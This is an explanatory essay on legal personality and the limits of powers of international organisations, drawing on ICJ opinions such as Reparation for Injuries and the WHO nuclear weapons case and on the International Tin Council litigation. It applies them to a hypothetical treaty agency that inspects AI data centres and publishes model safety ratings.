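# Legal Personality and the Limits of Powers in International Bodies for Governing AI

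## What legal personality and conferred powers are

An international organisation is a body that states create, usually by treaty, to do shared work. The United Nations (UN) is one, and others deal with civil aviation, public health or nuclear material. Proposals for a similar body for artificial intelligence (AI) go back several years. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) argued for an agency that would help governments write uniform standards, and other authors have wanted one with inspectors. Whoever drafts the treaty for such a body must settle whether it is a legal person, separate from its member states, and whether it may do only what the treaty lists or also what its tasks imply.

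### Four things an agency might want to do

Suppose thirty states set up an agency to inspect the data centres where companies train large AI models. Its director wants to rent offices, sign an agreement with a member state on how inspectors may enter the country, sue a supplier over faulty equipment, and inspect a data centre.

The agency needs domestic legal capacity for the lease and the lawsuit, which is the ability to contract, own property and sue in a country's courts. Section 3 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the Specialized Agencies* (1947) provides for the UN's specialised agencies (autonomous organisations, such as the World Health Organization, that have a formal agreement with the UN) to make contracts, acquire and dispose of property, and start legal proceedings. An AI agency would first have to become a specialised agency and accept the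 convention's standard clauses. Even then, only states that had joined the convention in respect of that agency would have to apply those clauses to it. Founders who do not want to wait for this can put a capacity clause in their own treaty.

The access agreement is different because it is itself a treaty. To be a party to it, the agency needs international legal personality, the standing to hold rights and duties under international law in its own name. It probably also needs a specific competence to make treaties. Klabbers (2025), in *The Vacuum Assumption in International Organizations Law*, observes that nobody doubts the general capacity of organisations to make treaties, yet lawyers assume that each organisation also needs a competence to do so, usually one limited to its functions. When an organisation lacks that competence, its officials often sign a memorandum of understanding instead,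 on the theory that it creates no legal obligation.

The agency needs a power to carry out the inspection. Legal personality does not entitle its staff to enter a building in a member state, just as registration as a company does not entitle a firm to search its neighbour's offices. The state must have agreed to inspections, either in the founding treaty or in another one.

A body can be a full legal person and still lack the power to take a particular action. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion that the World Health Organization (WHO) had requested, the International Court of Justice called the WHO a subject of international law but held that it had no competence to address whether the use of nuclear weapons is legal. Lawyers call an act beyond a body's powers ultra vires. The judges added that a procedurally correct vote does not cure this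 defect.

### The founding treaty

The constituent instrument is the treaty or statute that creates an international organisation and sets its purposes, organs and powers. It may be called a charter, constitution, statute or convention. A 2023 UN report to the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, treats these differences in name as insignificant.

The WHO's constitution is a fairly typical example. Its preamble sets out principles, Article 1 states the objective (the highest possible level of health for all peoples), and Article 2 lists the organisation's functions in 22 subparagraphs. Powers that the drafters wrote down are called express powers, and a list of them is an enumeration. The last subparagraph of Article 2 is a catch-all that lets the WHO take all necessary action to attain its objective. Catch-alls grant less power than their wording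 suggests. In 1996, the International Court of Justice considered this one and found no sufficient connection between it and the legality of nuclear weapons.

A constituent instrument must also provide for organs, at least one of which can express the organisation's own will, as distinct from that of the states voting in it. It normally includes a clause on legal status, and sometimes one on who decides what the treaty means. Seyersted (1964), in *Settlement of Internal Disputes of Intergovernmental Organizations by Internal and External Courts*, found that some constituent instruments, but "far from all", had procedures for disputes over interpretation. The UN Charter has no such general procedure. The San Francisco conference, which drafted it in 1945, expected each organ to interpret the parts that apply to its own work. Under a treaty like that, the AI agency's governing board would be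 the first to decide what powers the agency has, and its decision would quite possibly be final.

If a dispute reaches the International Court, the judges start from the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties. They read the terms in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They may also consider how the organisation has behaved, so inspections that members accepted in the early years could later support a wider reading of the treaty. But the practice must reflect agreement among the members. In the WHO's case, the judges refused to treat a single resolution that members had adopted over opposition as settling what the constitution meant.

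Founders can avoid a new treaty by having an existing organisation create a subsidiary organ, which has no legal personality of its own and acts under its parent's. A subsidiary organ can later become a separate organisation. The UN Industrial Development Organization began in 1966 as a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly, separated from the UN in 1979 and became a specialised agency in 1985.

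### Where personality comes from

Most lawyers trace legal personality to the will of the member states as expressed in the constituent instrument, but founders have seldom expressed that will. The table compares the clauses for the UN and three other bodies: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air transport; and the International Seabed Authority, which oversees mining of the deep seabed.

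| Body | Clause | Key words | What the clause covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Charter (1945), Article 104 | "such legal capacity as may be necessary" | Capacity within each member state |
| IAEA | Statute (1956), Article XV | "such legal capacity and such privileges and immunities" | Capacity and immunities within each member state |
| ICAO | Chicago Convention (1944), Article 47 | "Full juridical personality", "wherever compatible" with local law | Capacity within each member state |
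| International Seabed Authority | Law of the sea convention (1982), Article 176 | "international legal personality" | International personality, plus the necessary legal capacity |

The three older clauses concern leases and lawsuits. Only the law of the sea convention expressly confers international legal personality, and it covers the Authority's powers separately, in Article 157.

Klabbers explains the silence historically. The nineteenth-century telegraph and postal unions served their own members, and since nobody expected them to deal with outsiders, nobody thought to equip them for it. Dobbert, in *Evolution of the Treaty-Making Capacity of International Organizations*, reports another explanation from Jean Carroz, who wrote a 1952 thesis on the UN's personality. Carroz thought scholars were partly to blame because their quarrels over who could count as a person in international law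 had made governments reluctant to put anything clear in the Charter.

On the rival account, personality is a matter of fact. A body is a legal person if it has its own organs and tasks and is sufficiently independent of its members, whether or not they intended it to be one. Italy's Court of Cassation reasoned roughly this way in 1931, in a case brought by a Mr Profili, who sought compensation from the International Institute of Agriculture in Rome after it dismissed him. The lower courts had accepted the case because the institute was not a state, but the Court of Cassation refused it because the institute was autonomous and no single member could interfere in its internal affairs. Klabbers cautions against reading too much into the ruling, since the judges used personality to mean independence in a domestic setting. Its current sense, as a threshold for acting internationally, dates from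 the International Court's 1949 opinion in *Reparation for Injuries*.

The will theory can still apply when a treaty does not mention legal personality. Its adherents say that states which give an organisation international tasks must have meant it to be a legal person, and they call this an implied grant. The rival theory treats the same organs and tasks as the source of personality itself rather than as evidence of what the founders intended, but in most cases the two theories will lead to the same answer.

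They may still differ over states that never joined. If personality comes from the members' will, it is hard to see why a non-member should have to recognise it. In 1949 the International Court held that the UN's personality was valid against non-members too, but it relied on the UN having been founded by fifty states, the vast majority at the time. As Breuer (2011) notes in *Die Völkerrechtspersönlichkeit Internationaler Organisationen*, traditional legal thinking treats that holding as an exception for the UN because of its role in keeping the peace. A large AI-producing state outside the treaty might therefore decline to deal with an AI agency of thirty members as a legal person, and no clause in the treaty could fully prevent that.

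A clause stating that the body has legal personality is still useful among members because it prevents disputes over the question. After the Maastricht Treaty created the European Union in 1993, many lawyers argued that the Union had no international personality because the treaty did not mention it.

### What personality brings

The organisation can make treaties in its own name, within its competence. Carroz noticed that writers' reasoning on this point was close to circular, because they cited treaties both as proof that an organisation was a legal person and as a consequence of its being one. In 1966 another scholar, Chiu, asked whether treaty-making needed the concept of legal personality at all.

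An organisation with legal personality can also bring international claims, for instance when a state injures its staff. But only states can be parties to contentious cases before the International Court of Justice, so an authorised organisation usually requests an advisory opinion instead, which the parties can agree beforehand to treat as binding.

Privileges and immunities are protections, such as immunity from lawsuits, that let an organisation work without interference from a host state. They usually accompany legal personality but rest on specific treaty provisions. Section 4 of the United Nations convention of 1947 gives specialised agencies immunity from all legal process unless they waive it. With the same protection, the imaginary AI agency could sue its supplier without being open to a suit in return. Section 31 offsets this by requiring each agency to provide an appropriate way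 to settle contract disputes and other disputes of a private character.

The size of the offset is still under discussion. Oyarzabal (2026), a member of the International Law Commission, points out that disputes with private parties are far more common than disputes with states, and that they set immunity against the right of access to justice. *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* (Fife, 2026) describes the draft guidelines that the Commission's drafting committee produced in May 2026. Some members wanted to say that states "shall" respect immunity and others preferred "should". They settled on "is to be respected" and added a guideline on what organisations owe private parties in return. The offset would matter more to an AI agency than to most organisations, because its inspectors would see trade secrets, and a company whose secrets leaked would want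 somewhere to bring a complaint.

Finally, an organisation with personality is responsible for its own wrongful acts. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011) make separate personality part of the definition of an international organisation. Whether the members must also pay is a separate question, which creditors of the International Tin Council took to court in the 1980s.

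### Three accounts of powers

The strictest account rests on the principle of conferral, also called attribution, under which an organisation has only the powers its member states have given it. The related principle of speciality limits those powers to the particular purpose for which states created the organisation. Hardly anyone reads conferral so literally that it would confine the AI agency to the powers listed in its treaty. According to *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ*, even the states that argued for a narrow reading in the WHO's case allowed for implied powers that were absolutely necessary to the listed tasks.

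An implied power is one that lawyers read into the instrument because the organisation's tasks require it, although the drafters did not write it down. Some treaties call an implied power incidental when it serves an express one, such as the power to hire staff in order to inspect. This second account, conferral plus implied powers, is the orthodox one. The International Court of Justice set it out in 1996, saying that states normally confer powers expressly but that the "necessities of international life" may call for subsidiary powers too. A power is implied if it is essential to the performance of the organisation's duties, a test that goes back to the 1949 opinion.

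Finn Seyersted, who directed the IAEA's legal division in the 1960s, thought implied powers a fiction. He concluded in *International Personality of Intergovernmental Organizations* that organisations may perform any international act they are in a practical position to perform, on basically the same legal footing as states. In his view, these powers are inherent in being an organisation, and nobody has to show that they are necessary. *Notes on the inherent powers of international organizations* (Gadkowski, 2023) sets out the legal limits that Seyersted accepted. An organisation's constituent instrument may forbid an act, its purposes also confine what it may do, and it cannot bind its members, or exercise jurisdiction over their territory or nationals, without a special legal basis.

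The theory has a few supporters and more critics. Nigel White likes its simplicity, since a reviewer need ask only whether an act serves the organisation's purposes and whether the treaty expressly prohibits it. Manuel Rama-Montaldo objected that founding states choose an organisation's means as well as its ends, so a broad purpose does not permit every method the treaty leaves unmentioned. On this view, an organisation can have an armed force only if its treaty recognises that power, expressly or by implication. The objection seems right for any activity that intrudes on states, but weaker for internal administration. Gadkowski takes an intermediate position, rejecting the idea that organisations are equivalent to states but deriving their capacity to make treaties from customary international law.

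The choice of theory makes little difference to much of an agency's daily business. Suppose the AI agency wants a tribunal to hear staff complaints like the one in Profili, and its treaty does not mention one. On the orthodox account, the agency has to argue that it cannot function properly without the tribunal. For Seyersted, the power to set one up is inherent, so the agency does not have to argue for it.

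Inherent powers give the agency no right to enter a data centre because they do not extend to jurisdiction over states, even though the theory behind them sounds the most generous to organisations. Implied powers might give it that right. The German jurist Rudolf Bernhardt, whom Gadkowski discusses, held that implied powers, unlike inherent ones, can add to the members' obligations. An agency whose treaty required it to verify compliance, without mentioning inspections, would therefore do better to argue that the power to inspect is implied. A reluctant member would reply that the agency can verify compliance from reports alone.

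A willing state might offer the agency access by separate agreement. Seyersted held that jurisdiction over states or individuals needs a specific legal basis, but that this basis need not be in the constituent instrument. On his view, the agency could rely on the agreement if inspection fell within its purposes and nothing in the treaty forbade it. On the strictest reading of conferral, the agency would have to refuse, because one member's consent cannot enlarge the powers that all the members together have conferred.

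## International Court rulings that established and limited implied powers

The standard account, that international bodies have the powers conferred on them plus implied powers, comes from a few advisory opinions. No treaty sets out a general rule on implied powers, so judges developed one from particular disputes.

### Reparation for Injuries

In Jerusalem on 17 September 1948, members of the Jewish militant group Lehi shot dead Count Folke Bernadotte, a Swede who was the UN's mediator in Palestine. Several other people working for the UN died or were injured in the same period. The UN wanted compensation from the governments responsible. But states traditionally claim on behalf of their own nationals, and nothing in the Charter expressly allowed the UN to do the same for its staff.

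In December 1948 the General Assembly asked the International Court two questions. The first was whether the UN could bring an international claim against a state responsible for injuring one of its agents on duty, either for the UN's own loss (such as the cost of replacing a mediator) or for the loss to the victim and the victim's family. The second was how a claim for the victim, if allowed, would fit with the rights of the victim's own country. The Assembly named no defendant, but Israel was the obvious one in Bernadotte's case. Israel did not join the UN until 11 May 1949, a month after the judges answered, so it mattered in practice whether the UN could claim against a non-member.

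In *Reparation of Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), usually cited as *Reparation for Injuries*, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether the UN was an international person, because only a body with rights of its own can bring an international claim. Bringing a claim includes being able to protest, ask for an enquiry, negotiate, and go to a tribunal if the other side consents. The Charter's terms did not settle the question, so the Court looked for indirect evidence. Members had to assist the UN and carry out the Security Council's decisions. The UN had organs and special tasks, and it made agreements with its own members. The 1946 convention on its privileges and immunities also created rights and duties between the UN and each signatory, and the Court found it hard to see how such a convention could work unless both sides were international persons.

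The International Court of Justice concluded that the UN's founders intended it to exercise rights that only legal personality could explain, and that it was in fact exercising them. Supporters of both theories of personality can cite this conclusion, because the Court relied on both the founders' intent and the UN's actual conduct.

Legal personality alone did not give the UN the right to bring a claim. The judges said that a state has every right that international law recognises, but an organisation's rights depend on the functions stated or implied in its founding treaty and on how it has acted since. The UN could not work if 58 foreign ministries had to act together whenever somebody damaged its property or killed its envoy, so all fifteen judges agreed that it could claim for its own losses.

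The judges disagreed about whether the UN could claim for the victim's own loss. The majority held that the UN has the powers conferred on it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties", a test that lawyers still use. They reasoned that the UN sends agents on dangerous missions, and that an agent's home state may be unable or unwilling to claim if the agent is harmed. An agent who must rely on that state for protection may also become less independent of it, although Article 100 of the Charter requires independence. Some agents are stateless, and others may come from the state that injured them. The majority concluded that the UN had to be able to protect its agents itself, including by claiming for their losses.

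The majority held, by eleven votes to four, that the traditional rule on nationality did not bar the claim because the UN would be asserting its own right. Members owe the UN a duty to protect its agents, and a state that fails in that duty wrongs both the UN and the agent.

The reasoning on non-members is much thinner. The judges' holding on the fifty founding states is a single sentence that calls the UN's personality "objective", meaning that it exists for non-members too. They cited no treaty or custom for it. They assumed that the non-member was already responsible for the injury under some rule of international law, so the holding only prevented it from objecting that the UN lacked the capacity to claim. Even Judge Badawi Pasha, who wrote that organisations are deemed to exist only for the benefit of states that have joined them, voted with the others on claims for the UN's own losses.

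Green Hackworth, the American judge, was one of four who dissented in 1949 from the ruling that the UN could bring claims on behalf of victims. He agreed that the UN could bring claims for itself, because the Charter and the 1946 convention gave it legal capacity, and using that capacity required the power to negotiate with governments and assert its own claims. He accepted implied powers but derived them differently from the majority. He argued that an implied power must flow from an express power and be necessary to exercise it, and that a purpose or general duty was not a sufficient basis.

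He also disputed that the power was necessary. UN employees kept their nationality, and their governments could still claim for them. If the UN had paid a widow under a contract or an established policy, it could recover the payment as its own loss. He thought the argument about independence would also allow the civil aviation organisation, the International Monetary Fund and many other bodies to bring diplomatic claims, since they had almost the same clause on staff independence, yet nobody supposed that they could all do so. If states wanted the UN to have this power, they could agree to give it.

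Hackworth read the word "essential" more strictly than the majority did. He would have left claims for an agent's injuries to the agent's own state. This works less well when the agent is stateless or their own government is the wrongdoer, because no state would then bring the claim. He predicted that the UN would probably get all it needed in practice by claiming for its own losses. He was right in Bernadotte's case, since the UN claimed its own financial losses from Israel in 1950 and Israel paid.

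### Other rulings from 1926 to 1962

The majority had some precedent. In 1926 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the International Court's predecessor, considered whether the International Labour Organization could propose rules that protected employees but also restricted the employer's own work. The question arose from a ban on night baking. Exempting bakery owners would have made the ban hard to enforce and put bakeries that relied on employees at a disadvantage. The court held that the organisation could regulate the owners' work incidentally, and the judges of 1949 cited this opinion as the source of their principle.

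A year later the Permanent Court dealt with the European Commission of the Danube, which managed shipping on the lower river. Romania disputed the commission's powers on the stretch between Galatz and Braila. In a passage that the International Court of Justice quoted in 1996, the Permanent Court said that the commission had only the functions that its statute gave it for its special purpose, but could exercise them "to their full extent" unless the statute restricted it. Lawyers tend to quote the first part of that sentence against an organisation and the second part in its favour. The second part helps any agency with a well-drafted list of functions, because the agency need not find separate authority for every step in carrying them out.

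Implied powers next came before the International Court of Justice in a dispute over UN employees. The Secretary-General had dismissed eleven of them while American authorities were looking for communists on the UN's staff, and the UN's Administrative Tribunal had awarded them compensation. According to the Court's *Effects of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), he asked the General Assembly for $179,420 to cover the awards. Some governments did not want to pay and argued that the Assembly had no power to create a tribunal whose decisions bound it.

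The UN Charter has no clause on creating courts, but the International Court of Justice (1954) held that the UN had an implied power to create a tribunal for disputes with its staff. The Court reasoned that such disputes were inevitable, that no principal organ had authority to judge them, and that the UN's immunity kept them out of national courts. Leaving staff without a remedy would hardly be consistent with the UN's aim of promoting justice for individuals. The Court therefore considered a tribunal essential to the efficient working of the Secretariat.

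The governments also argued that, even if the UN could have a tribunal, an implied power covers only absolutely essential measures, and the Assembly could have managed with a tribunal whose judgments were not final. The judges agreed that it could have, but held that the Assembly alone could decide the precise nature and scope of the measure. This loosened the 1949 test considerably. An organisation has to show that it needs a certain kind of power, but it may then choose the form, even one more ambitious than it strictly needs. According to a United Nations note on the case, the court held by nine votes to three that the Assembly had no right to refuse the awards on any grounds.

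Hackworth dissented again. In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth* (1954), he wrote that the doctrine of implied powers exists to implement express powers, not to supplant or vary them. Article 22 already allowed the Assembly to create subsidiary organs. A subsidiary organ assists its parent and cannot bind it, so in his view the Assembly could not use implied powers to create a different kind of body with greater authority. This adds to his 1949 position the idea that a clause on a subject can rule out an implied power on the same subject. An organisation may therefore have fewer implied powers under a partly detailed treaty than under a vague one. The majority answered that the power to approve a budget does not include a right to reject debts the organisation already owes.

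The Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), now the International Maritime Organization, had a Maritime Safety Committee of fourteen members. Its convention required the Assembly to elect the members, at least eight of which had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 the Assembly passed over Liberia and Panama, which ranked among the top eight by registered tonnage, because many delegates thought the ships registered there really belonged to owners elsewhere. The International Court held in 1960, by nine votes to five, that the Assembly had not set up the committee lawfully, because its power to "elect" members did not include discretion to ignore the rule on the eight largest. The opinion limits implied powers more than it illustrates them, since it means that members cannot use a general power to vote as a way around an express condition in their own treaty.

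The UN sent a force to the Middle East in 1956 and a larger one to the Congo in 1960. The sums were large for the time, with the General Assembly appropriating $100 million for ten months in the Congo. Several members refused to pay their share, and some argued that only the Security Council could deal with the costs of peacekeeping. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice found by nine votes to five that these costs were expenses of the organisation, which the Assembly could divide among the members.

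The lasting part of the opinion is its presumption that UN action is not ultra vires when it can fairly be called appropriate for fulfilling one of the UN's stated purposes (International Court of Justice, 1962). "Appropriate" is a much lower standard than "essential". The Court linked the presumption to the fact that each UN organ makes the first decision about the extent of its own powers. It also distinguished the organisation's powers from those of its organs. If the wrong organ acts, that is an internal irregularity, and the organisation may still have to pay the resulting expenses.

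People who cite the presumption sometimes leave out its limits. The judges said that the UN's purposes are broad but not unlimited, and that spending for any other purpose would not count as an expense of the organisation. They also relied heavily on consent. The force in the Middle East entered Egypt with its government's agreement and had no mandate to fight its way in. The ruling required members to help pay for the force, but not to let it into their territory.

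### The World Health Organization's question

In May 1993 the WHO's member states, voting in the World Health Assembly, asked the International Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution, given the effects on health and the environment. Article 96 of the UN Charter allows specialised agencies such as the WHO to request opinions only on legal questions "arising within the scope of their activities". The judges agreed that the question was a legal one, but they had to work out what the WHO's activities were before they could decide whether they could answer it.

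The Assembly had relied on four of the 22 functions in Article 2 of the constitution: coordinating international health work, proposing conventions and recommendations, studying administrative and social techniques that affect public health, and taking any action necessary to achieve the organization's objective. The International Court of Justice accepted that Article 2 lets the WHO deal with the effects of nuclear weapons on health and take preventive measures to protect people. But the Assembly had asked whether using the weapons was lawful, and the judges found that none of the WHO's functions depended on the answer. Burns and radiation sickness are the same whether or not an attack is lawful, and doctors would need the same plans, studies and supplies.

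The WHO's best reply relied on its experts' conclusion that no health service could cope with the use of even one nuclear weapon, so the only treatment was to prevent nuclear war. The Assembly reasoned that prevention required clarity about the law. The judges answered that the WHO could take preventive action only if it fell within Article 2. They also pointed to the 1987 report on which the Assembly relied. The experts who wrote it had said it was not for them to outline the political steps for removing the threat, and had described the WHO's contribution as distributing information and promoting cooperation on health.

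The judges then applied the principle of speciality and said that, given the WHO's purposes, its constitution did not necessarily imply a power to address the legality of nuclear weapons. They also relied on the structure of the UN system, in which the UN has general powers and each specialised agency has powers in its own sector. The agencies' responsibilities "cannot encroach" on those of other parts of the system, and disarmament and the use of force are the UN's responsibility. Without this limit, an agency could address the legality of any weapon merely by showing that the weapon affected its objectives.

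An AI agency outside the UN system would face the general principle of speciality but not, or not directly, this second argument. Becoming a specialised agency would bring the standard immunities but would also expose it directly to that argument. AI already touches health, labour, aviation and weapons, and each has an international body that might complain of encroachment.

The court refused the request by eleven votes to three. The refusal had little practical effect, because the General Assembly had asked a similar question, which the court answered the same day. The opinion mattered more as a ruling on powers. The distinction between dealing with an effect and judging the conduct behind it came up again in 2018, when members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted on whether it could name attackers.

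Judge Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone thought his colleagues had answered the wrong question. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, he reads the WHO's request as asking whether the effects of nuclear weapons would breach the duties that states have accepted on health and the environment, not whether the weapons were illegal in themselves. In his view, that question was plainly within a health organisation's remit. He noted that the court had never before refused an advisory opinion for lack of jurisdiction, and that in 1982 it had made a special effort to interpret a badly drafted question.

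The difficulty with this rereading is that most of the duties Koroma lists come from the laws of war, such as the bans on poisoned weapons and on attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Judges who answered his version of the question would still largely have been deciding whether using the weapons was lawful.

His argument against a strict reading of speciality is stronger. The UN Charter mentions health in several places, and the Security Council had taken a growing part in humanitarian relief. If overlap counted as encroachment, he observed, the Council could be accused of encroaching on health. He would have allowed the WHO to rely on an implied power to seek legal guidance, given its long record of work on the subject, which included studies of nuclear war published in 1984 and 1987 and a large programme for people affected by the Chernobyl accident. The majority answered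 that all the WHO's earlier reports and resolutions on nuclear weapons concerned the weapons' effects, not their legality.

### Whether the court changed the law

The international lawyer Dapo Akande argued in the *European Journal of International Law* in 1998 that the court's 1996 WHO ruling departed from its earlier decisions. In his view, the judges had previously interpreted organisations' powers broadly, in light of their purposes, but interpreted the WHO's functions narrowly. He also criticised the idea that the responsibilities of UN bodies can be neatly separated.

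The judges of 1996 quoted the formula from *Reparation for Injuries* in full and cited the 1954 opinion alongside it, but they applied the test more strictly. If the judges of 1949 had reasoned in the same way, they could have said that a mediator's work is the same whether or not the UN can later claim compensation for his widow, and that her own government could claim instead. They would then have sided with Hackworth, who dissented. In 1949 "essential" meant something like "important for working efficiently and independently". By that standard, a legal ruling might well have been essential to the WHO, which regarded prevention as the only treatment for the effects of nuclear weapons.

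The judges' use of the 1962 opinion also supports Akande. They cited it for the point that each organ must first determine its own jurisdiction, but they did not apply the presumption of validity, which appears on the same page. Instead they considered a weaker presumption, that a resolution passed by the required majority is valid, and rejected it.

There is still a reasonable defence of the ruling. In the earlier cases, the UN wanted better means of doing its existing work, which included protecting its staff, running a secretariat and, above all, keeping the peace, whereas the WHO wanted to enter a new subject. Judges can consistently give an organization wide choice in how it does its work while strictly limiting the subjects it may take up. The 1962 presumption was also about the UN, whose purposes are far wider than health. And the court had to decide for itself whether it had jurisdiction,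 and could not leave that to a vote of the WHO's members.

The defence is weakest on what the WHO was trying to do. The WHO wanted to ask a court for advice, not to ban a weapon or inspect an arsenal, and asking for advice looks more like a means than a new subject. The agencies' fields also overlap in practice. The judges mentioned that the WHO had helped to draw up a code on moving radioactive waste between countries, which obviously also concerns the IAEA. Akande seems right that the court applied its test more strictly than before. It is less clear that the earlier opinions required the opposite result, since none of them involved a specialised agency acting in another body's field.

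### The tests applied to a published safety rating

The choice of test matters more for some disputed powers than for others. Suppose the thirty-member AI agency wants to publish a safety rating of a named commercial model. Its purpose under the treaty is to reduce serious harm from AI, and it has express powers to evaluate models and report the results to member governments. The treaty does not mention ratings or publication.

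| Test, strictest first | Origin | Result for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| The measure is absolutely essential | Some governments' argument in 1954, which the judges rejected | Fails |
| It is necessary for exercising an express power | Hackworth's dissents, 1949 and 1954 | Probably fails |
| Its subject is sufficiently connected with the listed functions, and the treaty necessarily implies it | International Court of Justice, 1996 | The subject passes, but necessity is open to dispute |
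| It is essential to the organisation's duties, with some freedom over its form | International Court of Justice, 1949, as loosened in 1954 | Passes if private reports are not enough |
| It is appropriate for a stated purpose, and therefore presumed valid | International Court of Justice, 1962 | Passes unless a challenger rebuts the presumption |

If implied powers had to be absolutely essential, an agency could hardly justify issuing a rating, because it could send governments a confidential report instead. Almost every measure has some substitute, so an agency under this test could do very little that its treaty did not spell out.

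Hackworth would ask which express power the rating serves, since the agency can both evaluate a model and report to governments without telling the public. The reporting clause already specifies who receives the results, so it might even count against the rating, as he thought Article 22 counted against the UN's tribunal. He would have much less to object to if the founders had added the words "and publish its findings", because a grade is one way of publishing a finding.

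Under the Court's 1996 approach, the content of the rating matters. A statement that a model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks is within the subject of an agency that evaluates models for safety. A statement that the company broke international law by releasing the model is much closer to what the WHO asked, since the test results would be the same whether or not the release was lawful. The agency would be wise to leave out the statement about legality. It would still have to show that its treaty necessarily implies a power to publish the safety finding.

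On the more generous reading of the 1949 opinion, whether publication is essential becomes a question of evidence. The agency could point to governments that received private warnings and did nothing, or to users in countries outside the treaty, who would never see its reports. Its case would be strongest for a model whose developer has put the weights (the numbers that make it work) on the internet for anyone to copy. No government can recall such a model, so a public warning may be the only useful step left. If the judges accepted that some kind of publication was essential, the 1954 opinion suggests that the agency could choose between a grade, a score and a written warning. They might still allow it less freedom than they allowed the UN, because the UN's tribunal affected the UN and its own staff, while a bad rating could cost an outside company a great deal of money.

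Publishing a rating is an appropriate way to reduce harm from AI, so the 1962 presumption shifts the burden of proof to an objecting government. That government would have to show that publication served some other purpose or broke a rule in the treaty, such as a duty to keep commercial information confidential. It would not be enough to show that the director published the rating when the decision belonged to the governing board, because that would be an internal irregularity. The presumption would not give the agency access to the model, so if the developer refused to cooperate, the agency could rate only what it could test from outside.

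## The International Tin Council and liability for an organisation's debts

If an AI agency wrongly costs a company money, the agency's own funds may not cover the loss, and the company will seek payment from the member states. The creditors of the International Tin Council did the same in the 1980s, and English judges had to decide whether a treaty body's members must pay its debts.

### How the Council ran out of money

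The Council, based in London, tried to keep the world price of tin between a floor and a ceiling. Its manager bought tin for a buffer stock when the price was low and sold it when the price was high. Twenty-three states and the European Economic Community belonged to the Council under the last of its six treaties, which took effect in 1982. Some members produced tin and others consumed it, and most important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes in each group.

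The treaty provided for 30,000 tonnes of tin paid for by governments and another 20,000 bought with loans, but the members never paid the full amount. According to a government answer in the UK Parliament (1985), their initial contributions were equivalent to 19,666 tonnes at £7,084 a tonne. That comes to about £139 million, of which Britain contributed £8 million.

*Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory, 1990) describes how the Council ran out of money. Members cut their exports to hold the price up, but Brazil, which had not joined, exported more, and so did smugglers in south-east Asia. The Council had also set its floor price in Malaysian ringgits while trading and borrowing in sterling. The ringgit rose with the dollar, so the floor in sterling rose from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to over £10,000 in early 1985. The manager used up his cash and continued to support the price with loans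 and futures contracts. When the pound recovered, the sterling value of the tin held by the banks as security fell, and the banks asked for more security. Malaysia alone had enough votes to block a lower floor. On 24 October 1985 the manager telephoned the London Metal Exchange to say that he had no funds left.

The Council's auditors put its gross liabilities at £897 million, more than six times what members had paid in. It owed about a third to sixteen financial institutions and the rest to metal brokers. It had tin to set against these debts, but about 120,000 tonnes, or eight months of world consumption, was now unsold in a market with hardly any buyers.

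People close to the Council disagreed about whether its members would pay its debts. In February 1984 a Bank of England official told the exchange not to assume that any government would step in. In May 1985 the Council's executive chairman told the members that they would have to pay any debts that the value of the tin did not cover.

The two sides nearly settled in early 1986. The creditors had proposed a new company to take over the Council's tin and debts and sell the tin over three years, with £200 million from governments, £50 million from brokers and £20 million from banks. Most members conditionally supported a revised version, but Indonesia and Thailand rejected it on 6 March. The next day a British minister told the UK Parliament (1986) that Britain had been prepared to accept its share.

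### The lawsuits

The creditors first pursued the Council, which had immunity in Britain under a government order of 1972. Standard Chartered Bank could sue because the Council had waived its immunity in the loan document. Brokers could go to arbitration because the Council's headquarters agreement with Britain required an arbitration clause in formal contracts with British firms. The bank and two brokers settled for some of the Council's remaining tin. Later creditors found almost nothing to seize. One broker, J. H. Rayner, won an arbitration award of about £16 million but could not collect it.

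So the creditors tried three ways to make the members pay. They asked the High Court to wind up the Council like an insolvent company, so that a liquidator could demand contributions from the members, but the judge held that he had no power to wind up an international organisation. They also asked for a receiver to take over any claims the Council had against its members, and they sued the members directly. The last two attempts reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court.

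In *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989), which lawyers usually call *J. H. Rayner v Department of Trade and Industry* after another of the joined cases, all five judges in the House of Lords ruled against the creditors. They started from the British constitutional rule that the government makes treaties but only Parliament can change the law, so a treaty creates no rights in an English court until legislation brings it into domestic law. No legislation had done this for the tin treaty, so the judges had only the 1972 order, which gave the Council "the legal capacities of a body corporate".

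The creditors first argued that the Council was merely a name under which the members traded together, because the order gave it legal capacities but did not incorporate it. Lord Oliver, who gave the fullest reasons, replied that states can already make contracts and own land, so an order giving them those capacities would have been pointless. The capacities had to belong to a separate legal person, the Council. There was also a good reason not to make the Council an ordinary British company, since one member's courts could then have wound it up.

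The second argument was that, although the Council was a separate person, its members were liable alongside it, as partners are in a Scottish firm. The judges agreed that Parliament could create such a body, as it had in 1844 when it made shareholders liable for their companies' debts. But that had required express words, and the 1972 order had none. In English law only the parties to a contract are liable on it, and the members were not parties to the contracts the Council had signed.

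The banks argued mainly that, under international law, states which set up a trading organisation must guarantee its debts unless the treaty clearly provides otherwise. Lord Oliver answered that any such liability would come from the treaty, which English judges could not enforce. He accepted that this would hold even if the members had expressly promised in the treaty to underwrite every debt. He also found no such rule in international law. Sixteen other treaties expressly excluded members' liability, but a great many had no provision on it, and most of the scholars who supported the rule had published after the lawsuits began.

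Finally, the creditors argued that the Council had acted as its members' agent. This argument also depended on interpreting the treaty, and the brokers' standard contract described both sides as principals. The request for a receiver failed for the same reason as the banks' argument, because any right the Council had to money from its members came from the treaty.

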